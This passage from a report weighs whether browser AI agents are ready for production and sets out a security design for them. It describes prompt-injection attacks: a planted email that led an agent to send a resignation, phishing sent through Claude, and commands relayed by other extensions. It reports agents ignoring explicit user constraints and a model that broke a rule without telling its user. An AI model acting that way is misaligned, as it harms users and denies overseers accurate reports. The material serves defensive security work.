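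At a rate below 0.01%, a company whose agents produced a million responses a day could see up to 100 such attempts daily. The rate for browser agents might be higher or lower, because Anthropic monitored many kinds of work, including some test runs.

An agent that resists prompt injection can still overreach by doing things its user didn't authorize. Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 against planted instructions, yet Anthropic found that it ignored explicit constraints about as often. Automatic review may catch some of these actions, though a similar reviewer in Claude Code missed some real cases of overreach. Anthropic published attack rates for Claude in Chrome when it announced general availability, but no rate for overreach.

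## The argument that browser agents are not ready, and the replies

Anthropic's near-perfect test results and Zenity's successful attacks both appeared in August 2026, and people cite them to support opposite conclusions about whether browser agents are ready for production. They disagree partly because "production" can refer to at least three situations.

### Three meanings of "production"

In *supervised consumer use*, a company offers the agent to the public and expects each customer to watch it. Willison's blog (*163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*) gives an example from December 2025. He had forgotten how he set up a rule for his website, so he signed in to his Cloudflare account and asked Claude in Chrome to find it. He watched the agent "like a hawk" for the minute and 45 seconds it took. OpenAI built some supervision into its Atlas browser. According to Fortune (2025), Atlas had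 a Watch Mode for sensitive sites and a logged-out mode in which the agent worked without the user's credentials.

In *restricted company use*, an employer allows the agent on chosen sites. Anthropic lets enterprise administrators limit Claude in Chrome to approved domains. According to Cyber Security 360's *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa*, Google sells agent features in Chrome Enterprise Premium, and one example is an agent that signs in to suppliers' billing sites and reconciles invoices. Google applies the employee's access limits to the agent, and the employer can block the agent from sending personal data to public AI models.

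In *unattended use*, the agent works with nobody watching, in a full session that is signed in to everything its user is signed in to. An example would be Ana leaving her agent to handle a month of paperwork overnight.

Consumers who supervise a browser agent rely on their own attention as the safeguard, while companies that restrict one rely on a short list of sites. Success in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the other, and unattended use has neither safeguard. The same product can also move between these settings. When Anthropic made Claude in Chrome available on every paid plan, it also introduced automatic approval, so some customers have probably stopped watching what the agent does.

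### The argument

Critics of browser agents seldom state their whole argument in one place, but it has roughly four premises:

1. A general browser agent must combine broad authority with untrusted content.
2. No known method guarantees that its model will ignore hostile instructions.
3. Present checks do not confine the damage to what the user authorised.
4. Companies should not widely deploy a product with these properties.

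If all four premises are true, companies should not widely deploy general browser agents yet. The last one is a judgement about acceptable risk, so test results alone can't settle it.

### Broad authority and untrusted pages

OpenAI accepts much of the case for the first premise. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the agent may encounter hostile text in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums or any web page, and can take many of the actions its user could. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to estimate the possible harm by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. For an agent in Ana's everyday browser, that would be like letting a stranger use her computer while she is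 signed in to her mail and bank.

However, many errands don't need a general agent. OpenAI recommends using logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't require the user's accounts, and giving specific instructions rather than broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Anthropic's 2025 pilot blocked financial sites, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Logged-out mode and blocked financial sites don't hinder someone who wants to compare prices.

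Narrowing works less well when the task involves both a private account and text from strangers. David C describes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Ana's agent would lose the right to upload her report as soon as it read another visitor's comment on the portal. She would be safe from the comment, but the agent could not finish the errand unless something hid the comment from it.

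Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests show the same tradeoff. Firefox AI Mode, the least risky product, could also do the least. The University of Washington, where both researchers work, reports that there is no clear way yet to fix the problems while keeping the capabilities. The tradeoff seems real for general agents, but a company can avoid it by selling a narrower product.

### No guarantee against hostile instructions

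David C explains the second premise by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text entered on a website runs as a command in the site's database. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from all the text it has received. David C calls these models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

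The main vendors don't guarantee protection against prompt injection either. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Parker describes Gemini's planning model as inherently vulnerable to it, and Anthropic tells users of its extension that the chance of an attack is "still non-zero".

They reply that attacks can become rare without becoming impossible. OpenAI trained a model to attack its browser agent, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Before using an attack, the model could try it on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning, and revise the attack. Outsiders can't see that reasoning. The model found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In one case, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then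 trained the agent against the new attacks and gave the improved version to all Atlas users. Anthropic similarly adds each attack that succeeds against a current model to a library, which it uses to train later models and safeguards.

This work probably makes agents safer, but it also shows why their safety is not guaranteed. OpenAI found this new class of attacks two months after it released Atlas to the public.

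In June 2026, Willison wrote about a public challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to make an AI assistant reveal a secret by emailing it. All 6,000 attempts failed. Willison concluded that training does seem to make attacks much harder, but he still wouldn't recommend a production system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. His caution is reasonable because, even if the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 0.05%. A professional attacker might also do better than the volunteers.

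Low attack rates therefore leave the premise standing but make it less important. How much less depends on what happens when an attack succeeds.

### Whether present checks contain the damage

The best evidence for the third premise is that researchers have made shipped agents do things their users never authorised. Roesner and Kohlbrenner transferred data between sites in Atlas, and Zenity attacked five products. The University of Washington also describes a possible failure in which an agent ignores an instruction on a page but stores it, then later acts on it because its memory no longer shows where the instruction came from. According to SC Media, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury considers it mostly useless to tell a model what not to do and wants hard limits written in code.

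Google's layered design is a serious reply because it includes such limits. In addition to the critic, the origin limits and the confirmations, Chrome runs a classifier that checks every page for planted instructions while the main model is planning. The classifier can stop actions that are based on a page it flags. Google's automated tests concentrate on attacks that could reach many people, for example through ads, and on lasting harm such as unwanted payments or stolen credentials. Google also offers up to $20,000 to researchers who break the agent's security boundaries. Parker presents the layers as making attacks difficult and costly, but not impossible.

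Cyber Security 360 finds the design partly convincing, since the origin limits follow a fixed rule but the critic is a model. The outlet adds that Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests before Google refined those limits, so Chrome may now be safer than it was in their tests. Gemini may also be safer now than when Zenity attacked it, since Google has fixed the flaws that the attack exploited.

Stricter rules can limit the damage further, but they can also block legitimate tasks. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode on personal ChatGPT accounts, which limits outgoing requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Willison approved of it because the limits don't depend on an AI model's judgement, though he inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said the mode is "not meant for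 everyone" because it reduces what ChatGPT can do. A browser agent under similar limits might not be able to upload Ana's report, since an upload is an outgoing request that carries private data.

The premise is weaker for restricted company use, where a list of approved domains can keep a misled agent away from every other site, though the agent could still misuse the sites on the list. Nunzio Fiore runs Memori, an Italian company that sells software for managing AI agents. He told Cyber Security 360 that incidents come from legitimate agents whose limits nobody wrote down, such as a tool given permission to read that has gained the ability to write. He cited a Cloud Security Alliance finding that agents had already exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. That figure covers AI agents in general, and Fiore has a commercial interest in the problem, but it suggests that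 companies often fail to set the limits this defence depends on.

### What a small attack rate means at scale

Anthropic's advice for its extension gives an attack success rate of less than 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose the rate is exactly 0.08%, and call each occasion when an agent reads a planted instruction a hostile encounter. With a success rate p and n encounters, the expected number of successes is n × p. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one success is

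1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0008, this gives:

| Hostile encounters | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | Almost certain |

Cutting the rate to a tenth would reduce the 800 successes to 80. An attacker would then need about 10,000 independent tries instead of 1,000 to have a 55% chance of success.

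The figure of 800 requires only that 0.08% is the true average success rate. The 55% also requires that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely because agents that use the same model tend to respond to the same text in similar ways. In an extreme case, one attack in 1,250 might always work and the others never. An attacker who picked one attack at random and repeated it 1,000 times would then have a 0.08% chance of succeeding at all, but if the attack worked, it would work all 1,000 times. Similar behaviour across agents can therefore make incidents rarer but much larger.

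Attackers' success rate also rises as they learn between tries and falls as vendors fix weaknesses. David C notes that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so the agent's failed actions could warn defenders early.

The 0.08% figure is uncertain. Anthropic presents it as an upper figure, but it comes from an internal test that combined known techniques, so it doesn't cover undiscovered ones. It is probably based on the single success in 1,290 attempts reported for Opus 4.8. If so, and if the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002% to 0.43%, or 20 to 4,300 successes per million hostile encounters.

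The calculation also leaves out how often agents encounter hostile text. If one page in 100,000 contained a planted instruction, agents would have to read 100 billion pages to encounter a million of them. Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do, since one might add a false sentence to a summary and another might empty a mailbox.

### How much risk is acceptable

OpenAI compares prompt injection with the scams that target people, which nobody has eliminated either. Companies give employees email accounts even though employees fall for phishing emails. By that standard, an agent should be acceptable once it is at least as careful as the person it works for. In Anthropic's test, paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the company's automatic reviewer did, which gives this reply some support. Willison agrees that automatic review is better than constantly asking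 people to approve actions, though he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

The comparison with people is incomplete, however. Kohlbrenner says that agents are still open to attacks "that human users wouldn't fall for". Anthropic's testers were approving commands during a programming task, which is different from recognising a scam. Ana still reads her own mail and remains a target, so the agent gives attackers a second way into the same accounts. A fairer study would give people and agents the same errands on the same hostile pages and compare the losses.

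Another reply is that adults may accept a risk for convenience. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, doubts that ordinary users can make good decisions about this risk. Some of the people at risk also did not agree to it. When Zenity made Claude send phishing emails from a user's account, everyone who received them was a potential victim.

David C worries about deploying browser agents first and adding protection later. Websites followed that order with SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many sites relied on databases and few had protected them, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. A vendor could answer that the web was worth having during that decade. But prompt injection has no effective fix, whereas SQL injection had one that developers were slow to adopt. Vendors who wait for a complete fix might never deploy browser agents, and those who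 deploy now must plan for some attacks to succeed.

### Public positions on readiness

Anthropic has changed its position on supervised consumer use. In August 2025, it said it still had vulnerabilities to fix before general availability. A year later, it said it was confident enough in its defences to release the extension widely, citing its attack rates and the check on each action.

OpenAI's withdrawal of its Atlas browser is poor evidence that the company considers browser agents unready. OpenAI did not present the withdrawal as a concession to critics, gave no security reason for it, and moved the agent features into other products. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) reports that Atlas launched on 21 October 2025, with agent mode as a preview for paying users. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 July 2026 as the planned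 date of the announcement and 9 August as the browser's last day, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser is gone. Atlas therefore lasted less than ten months, not the 20 that SC Media reported.

Kohlbrenner disagrees with Anthropic about consumers. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," he told the University of Washington, though he added that they may be in time. He meant agents in browsers that hold the user's credentials, and his tests were from early 2026. In their FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner give users the milder advice to "proceed with caution". Microsoft partly funded their research through gifts, and they rate Microsoft's Edge among the more secure browsers. They based that rating on Edge's agent being able to do less, which is in their published results.

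The research and advisory firm Gartner recommended in December 2025 that companies block AI browsers until they can manage the risks adequately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that Gartner's concerns included agents booking the wrong flights and employees using agents to complete their security training. Better resistance to prompt injection would solve neither problem. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 replied that blanket bans rarely last, and recommended assessing the AI service behind each browser. David C also favors judging each system separately, and says that a system that can't tolerate the risk remaining after other protections may not be a good use for a language model.

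Willison wrote in August 2025 that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". Four months later, he called his Cloudflare task a very positive experience but remained deeply sceptical of browser agents.

The vendors' own advice supports the critics' case against leaving an agent unattended in a browser signed in to everything. OpenAI told Atlas users to limit logged-in access and check each confirmation carefully, and Anthropic recommends close review when the stakes are high.

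## What a security model for production would have to include

Vendors expect some attacks on browser agents to succeed, so a company that lets an agent work unattended must be able to limit, trace and stop the damage. The table lists eleven components it would need. Most exist in some form, but often only in one product or a research prototype.

| Component | Failure it answers | What exists | What is missing |
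|---|---|---|---|
| Stated threat model | Vendors test planted text but seldom fake sites or hostile extensions | Published attack rates, mainly from Anthropic | A common set of attackers for every vendor to test against |
| Grant tied to the task | An agent with one errand can use the whole session | Site lists; research systems with finer rules | A reliable way to turn ordinary requests into limits |
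| Separate agent identity | Websites and records can't tell the agent from the user | OAuth extensions; company identity systems | Support on ordinary websites |
| Limits outside the model | A misled model ignores its instructions | Chrome's origin limits; CELLMATE and SPIDES | Page labels and sitemaps from websites |
| Approval for consequential actions | People approve almost everything when asked often | Confirmations before payments and messages | Prompts that show where an address or price came from |
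| Checks at the receiving service | A valid credential carries an unauthorised request | Hossen's test server | A way to tell a real service what the task allows |
| Protection from other extensions | Another extension gives commands in the user's place | Fixes for individual flaws | Attack rates that include this route |
| Shared limits and revocation | Two agents, or one retry, exceed the user's limit | Duplicate detection at some services | One record that covers every agent and service |
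| Usable logs | Records attribute the agent's actions to the user | Step lists and permission histories | Evidence that links each action to a grant |
| Administrator controls | Employees allow more than their company would | Lists of allowed and blocked sites | Limits on prices, quantities and recipients |
| Testing, updates and disclosure | Researchers find new attacks after release | Automated attacks; rewards for researchers | Comparable results from all vendors |

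These components depend on one another. For example, suppose Ana asks an agent to buy one replacement part for the office printer for under $200 from a supplier on her company's list, and to send the receipt to Alice in accounts.

### Before the agent starts

A threat model for this errand would identify who might interfere and what each controls. A stranger can write a review on the supplier's page, and a criminal can build a copy of the supplier's site. The agent could also order the wrong part without anyone misleading it. The company should list the threats it is not defending against, such as malware that already controls Ana's computer.

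Someone then has to turn Ana's sentence into limits that software can check. Under Silverlock's proposal, the company would write a template for office purchases once, and the system would fill it in for each errand. Ana's completed grant might allow:

- one unit of the part number she gave
- any seller on the company's supplier list
- a total below $200, including tax and delivery
- delivery to the office
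- one message containing the receipt, to Alice's address in the company directory
- one hour to finish

Ana didn't say whether the $200 included delivery. If the template doesn't settle this, the agent will have to decide at checkout, where text on the supplier's page could influence it.

Company rules can narrow this grant. If Ana needs her manager's approval to spend more than $150, the limit becomes $150. Anything the grant doesn't mention is forbidden. The agent receives a credential that names the agent, Ana and the task, and expires when the task ends.

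The system must also confirm that Ana started the task. In the LayerX and BragJack attacks, attackers gave agents commands through other extensions. An attacker who can start a task might also be able to choose its grant. Requiring a fingerprint check outside the web page before any task that spends money would make such attacks harder.

Current products would leave the last step to Ana. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases in any mode, although it has said in its Chrome Web Store listing that Claude asks before making one. In an example from Parker, Chrome's agent adds a T-shirt to a shopping cart and asks the user to take over at the payment page.

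### Checks during the purchase

An agent that could finish the purchase would need checks at four points:

1. Before it opens a site, software compares the address with the supplier list. A convincing copy at another address fails.
2. While it reads, the page's text may help it find the part but cannot change the grant.
3. Before it pays, software checks the seller, part number, quantity, total and delivery address. Ana then confirms the order.
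4. Before it sends the receipt, software checks the attachment and the recipient.

The order could change between the check and the payment. To prevent this, Silverlock would have the harness assemble the complete request, get approval for that exact version, and send it unchanged. If the supplier raised the total to $210 after approval, the harness would have to submit the new request for another check, which would fail.

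This is hard to do in a browser because a click on "Pay now" contains none of those details. The software would have to inspect the outgoing web request, as CELLMATE does, or the supplier would have to offer agents a purchasing tool with separate fields for the price and quantity. The supplier could also compare the order with Ana's grant, but an ordinary shop has no way to receive the grant.

Silverlock adds a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet, which removes some of the agent's abilities during a task and never restores them. If the receipt showed the company's account number, for example, the system could cut the agent off from every outside website, leaving only the message to Alice, before releasing the receipt. If any part of the system failed to confirm the new restriction, the agent would not get the receipt.

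The ratchet can also block legitimate work. If the agent opened an old receipt to look up the part number, it would lose access to the supplier before it could buy anything. Silverlock predicts that broad restrictions will cause such problems and suggests using the blocked actions to improve the next version of the template.

### A request for an extra recipient

A supplier's order page might tell buyers to send a copy of their receipts to a warranty address. The agent may be unable to tell whether this is an attack or a genuine requirement.

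The system can handle both cases by applying Zhou and Zhang's distinction between information that settles a choice within the grant and a request to extend the grant. The company directory can supply Alice's address because Ana already chose Alice. The supplier's page can supply the price but is not allowed to add a recipient. The system therefore sends the receipt to Alice and blocks the copy.

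If Ana wants the warranty, Zhou and Zhang would let her approve the extra recipient as a separate decision. The prompt should show that the address came from the supplier's page. Silverlock would make her start a new task instead, which is less convenient but stops a misled agent from collecting permissions through a series of small requests. The company could also add the supplier's warranty address to the template so that nobody has to ask again.

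The system should keep Ana's original approval rather than rely on the agent's notes. If she approves sending the receipt to one warranty address and the agent later summarises this as "Ana agreed to share the receipt", the summary omits the limit she set.

### Two sub-agents and one part

To save time, the agent might send two sub-agents to different suppliers and give each permission to buy one part. If both check for an existing order before either places one, both will buy the part and Ana will get two.

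*Atomic reservation* prevents this. Before ordering, a sub-agent has to reserve the part in a record that both share. The system checks how many parts remain and makes the reservation in one indivisible step, so the other sub-agent cannot act between the check and the reservation. The number still available is

available = L − C − R

where L is the task's limit, C is the number of confirmed purchases, and R is the number reserved, including any order whose outcome is unknown. For Ana's errand, L is 1.

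| Event | Confirmed (C) | Reserved (R) | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task starts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The first sub-agent reserves the part | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The system refuses the second sub-agent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The first sub-agent's payment request times out | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome A: the supplier confirms the order | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome B: the supplier confirms that no order exists | 0 | 0 | 1 |

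The second sub-agent can buy the part only after outcome B. The record works only if every purchase goes through it, because a sub-agent that could order through Ana's ordinary signed-in session would bypass the count.

### A payment request that times out

If a payment request times out while an agent is ordering a part for a broken printer, the agent doesn't know whether the supplier received the order. It might buy a second part if it tries again, or leave the printer broken if it gives up.

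Developers of conventional software prevent duplicate orders by attaching the same identifier, often called an *idempotency key*, to every attempt at a given order. If the supplier supports the method, its system recognises the repeat and does not create another order.

An agent can accidentally defeat this. Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout, it may change the order, split it in two or switch to another tool, and the new request may not carry the old identifier. A different supplier would not recognize the identifier. The shared reservation still protects Ana, because the first order counts against the limit wherever the agent tries next.

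Some services can prevent a duplicate order without reporting whether the first one succeeded. The system then needs the order's status from the supplier or a reliable record of it. An email that reads "payment failed, please try again" isn't enough, because an attacker could have written it. Until the status is clear, the system must either keep the reservation, which delays the repair, or release it, which risks a second purchase. Zhou and Zhang treat this as an open problem when several services are involved. For a printer part, Ana could phone the supplier to check the order.

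### What revocation cannot undo

Suppose Ana cancels the task while she is waiting. Revoking the grant stops the agent from trying again, but only the supplier can cancel a request it has already received. If the order went through, Ana may be able to return the part for a refund.

Ana can correct many mistaken orders afterwards, but she cannot undo a disclosure. If the agent has sent the receipt to a stranger, revoking the agent's access will not bring it back. Revocation can stop the agent from opening the receipt again, but a copy in the agent's notes needs separate controls. The system should therefore be especially strict about who the agent can send information to.

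Sub-agents may also continue working after the main agent has stopped, so the system has to revoke their authority too. This is more complicated when a sub-agent also works for other people. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a research system that keeps a shared agent accessible as long as at least one independent authorisation for it remains valid. A colleague's task would then keep running after Ana cancelled hers.

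### Records of what happened

If two parts arrive, the company will want to know which agent ordered each one and who authorised it. But the supplier's records may show only that both orders came from Ana's account.

Silverlock proposes a log that software can add to but not rewrite. The entries come from the systems that enforce the limits, so the log does not depend on the model's account of its own actions. That account can be wrong even without an attacker, as when a version of Opus 5 broke a rule and didn't tell its user. Each entry records the task, the person who started it, the agent acting at the time, the operation, the destination, the policy decision and the outcome. It also distinguishes reading data from changing it, because an agent that read ten thousand records creates a different problem from one that altered them.

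A log can be useful without recording everything. Silverlock advises against saving all prompts and responses, which may include customers' private information. The log will also have gaps wherever the agent can act outside the enforcing software, and the company should know where those gaps are.

Shipped products offer simpler records. Chrome's agent lists its steps as it works, and the user can pause or stop it. Claude in Chrome has a permission history in its settings. These records would help Ana follow her purchase, but an investigator would also need to know which rule allowed each step.

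The people harmed may have no access to these records. If an agent placed false orders with a supplier, the supplier would see the orders but not the agent's log. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the safety guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for leaving victims exposed.

Companies can also use their logs to improve the permissions they grant. If hundreds of purchases succeeded without using a particular permission, Silverlock's system would suggest removing it. If the system kept blocking attempts to send receipts to the same warranty address, it might suggest allowing that address. A person has to review each suggestion, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a rarely used permission may be necessary in an emergency. Approved changes apply only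 to future tasks.

### What administrators can set today

Anthropic lets owners of Team and Enterprise accounts turn Claude in Chrome on or off for the whole organisation and set lists of allowed and blocked sites. Anthropic recommends starting with a short list of trusted sites and a small group of employees. Enterprise customers with custom roles can restrict the extension to certain roles, and a Chrome policy can limit which organisation's account works with it. The connection to 1Password is off until an administrator enables it.

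For Ana's purchase, an administrator could limit Claude to the approved suppliers, but none of these settings would limit the price or quantity, or ensure that the receipt goes only to Alice. Limits on price and quantity are less urgent for now because Anthropic bans purchases, but the agent could still send a receipt to the wrong person through an allowed website.

Administrators should check whether the extension is enabled for their organisation, because Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about the default. The guide to admin controls says the extension is off by default on Enterprise plans. Another Anthropic page says it turns on by default unless the organisation has already disabled it or has enabled the HIPAA setting, which is for organisations covered by the US health privacy law. That page also says the site lists apply to the browser built into Claude's desktop app, so administrators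 don't need to maintain separate lists for it.

Google has similar controls for auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome. According to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, administrators can set separate policies to control the feature, list allowed addresses and list blocked ones. The guide lists auto browse as not yet available to managed users, but the guide may be out of date, since Cyber Security 360 describes Google selling agent features to companies.

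Production use would need a faster way to stop agents than Chrome's Gemini settings provide. Changes to those settings usually take effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone. If an administrator discovered an attack and switched off Gemini, it might stay on for some employees for up to a day.

Companies can also reduce the risk of attacks like BragJack by using Chrome's management tools to control which extensions employees install. This doesn't help home users, and it fails if a company approves an extension that later turns malicious. The vendor still has to make sure its agent accepts commands only from the user.

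### Testing, updates and rewards

A smooth purchase is a weak test of shared limits, because nothing times out and no second agent tries to buy the part. Zhou and Zhang recommend tests that deliberately introduce such problems. A tester could delay the supplier's reply, revoke the grant halfway through or send two sub-agents at once, and then count the parts ordered. The tester should also count the legitimate purchases that the system blocked, since a system that refused every order would never exceed a limit.

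Google tests Chrome's agent by using malicious test sites to attack it automatically. Security researchers write the first attacks, and language models produce variations. Engineers can then see whether a change to the agent makes attacks succeed more often. Chrome's automatic updates deliver fixes quickly.

In December 2025, Google revised the rules of its reward programme to explain how outside researchers could examine Chrome's agent features. It offers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries, which suggests that researchers may not need to build a complete attack, although the detailed rules could require more. OpenAI wanted a complete attack when it declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report on Atlas. A vendor that accepts evidence of a broken boundary can fix it before an attacker works out the remaining steps.

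### Standards and drafts

Few of the documents about agent security are finished standards, and some have no formal status. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens, which it wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA for federal agencies and cloud providers. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) reports that the guidelines cover how long tokens last, how to revoke them and how to detect stolen ones. They deal mainly with digitally signed tokens. Many session cookies are not signed this way, so the guidelines may not help much with an agent that uses Ana's ordinary session.

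NIST's work on agents is less advanced. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft proposal for a project on agent identity. They asked how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to protect its logs from tampering. They planned to begin with agents inside companies and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. The first stage would therefore not cover the supplier's side of a purchase by Ana's agent, because the supplier would be dealing with an outside agent.

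In August, NIST staff warned against some common shortcuts in a post, Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* summarises the post in Japanese. The post discourages users from sharing their own credentials with agents and warns that frequent approval requests lead people to agree automatically. As one alternative, it describes a "flight plan" that a person approves in advance and that limits the agent's actions, much like Ana's grant.

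*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post published in October, sets out NIST's ten design principles. They drew on more than 600 responses to the February draft and cover both companies and consumers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy all ten, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

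The OAuth extensions for agents are also at different stages:

| Document | Status | Use in Ana's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Published standard | Gives the agent a narrower token that can identify it |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Published standard | Stops a thief from using the token without its key |
| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | Published standard | Can describe a payment's amount and payee |
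| OAuth 2.1 | Draft when NIST wrote in February 2026 | Provides the basis for MCP's authorisation rules |
| AAuth | Draft, version 09 | Would identify each running agent and, optionally, its task |

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists the ten main risks for agentic applications, including attackers redirecting an agent's goal, misuse of its tools, and abuse of its identity and privileges. Ana's company could use the list to check its threat model for omissions, but it is not a certification standard.

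A supplier that chose to support the published OAuth standards could receive most of the details of Ana's grant through them. It would still need its own way to recognise a repeated order and report whether the first one went through.
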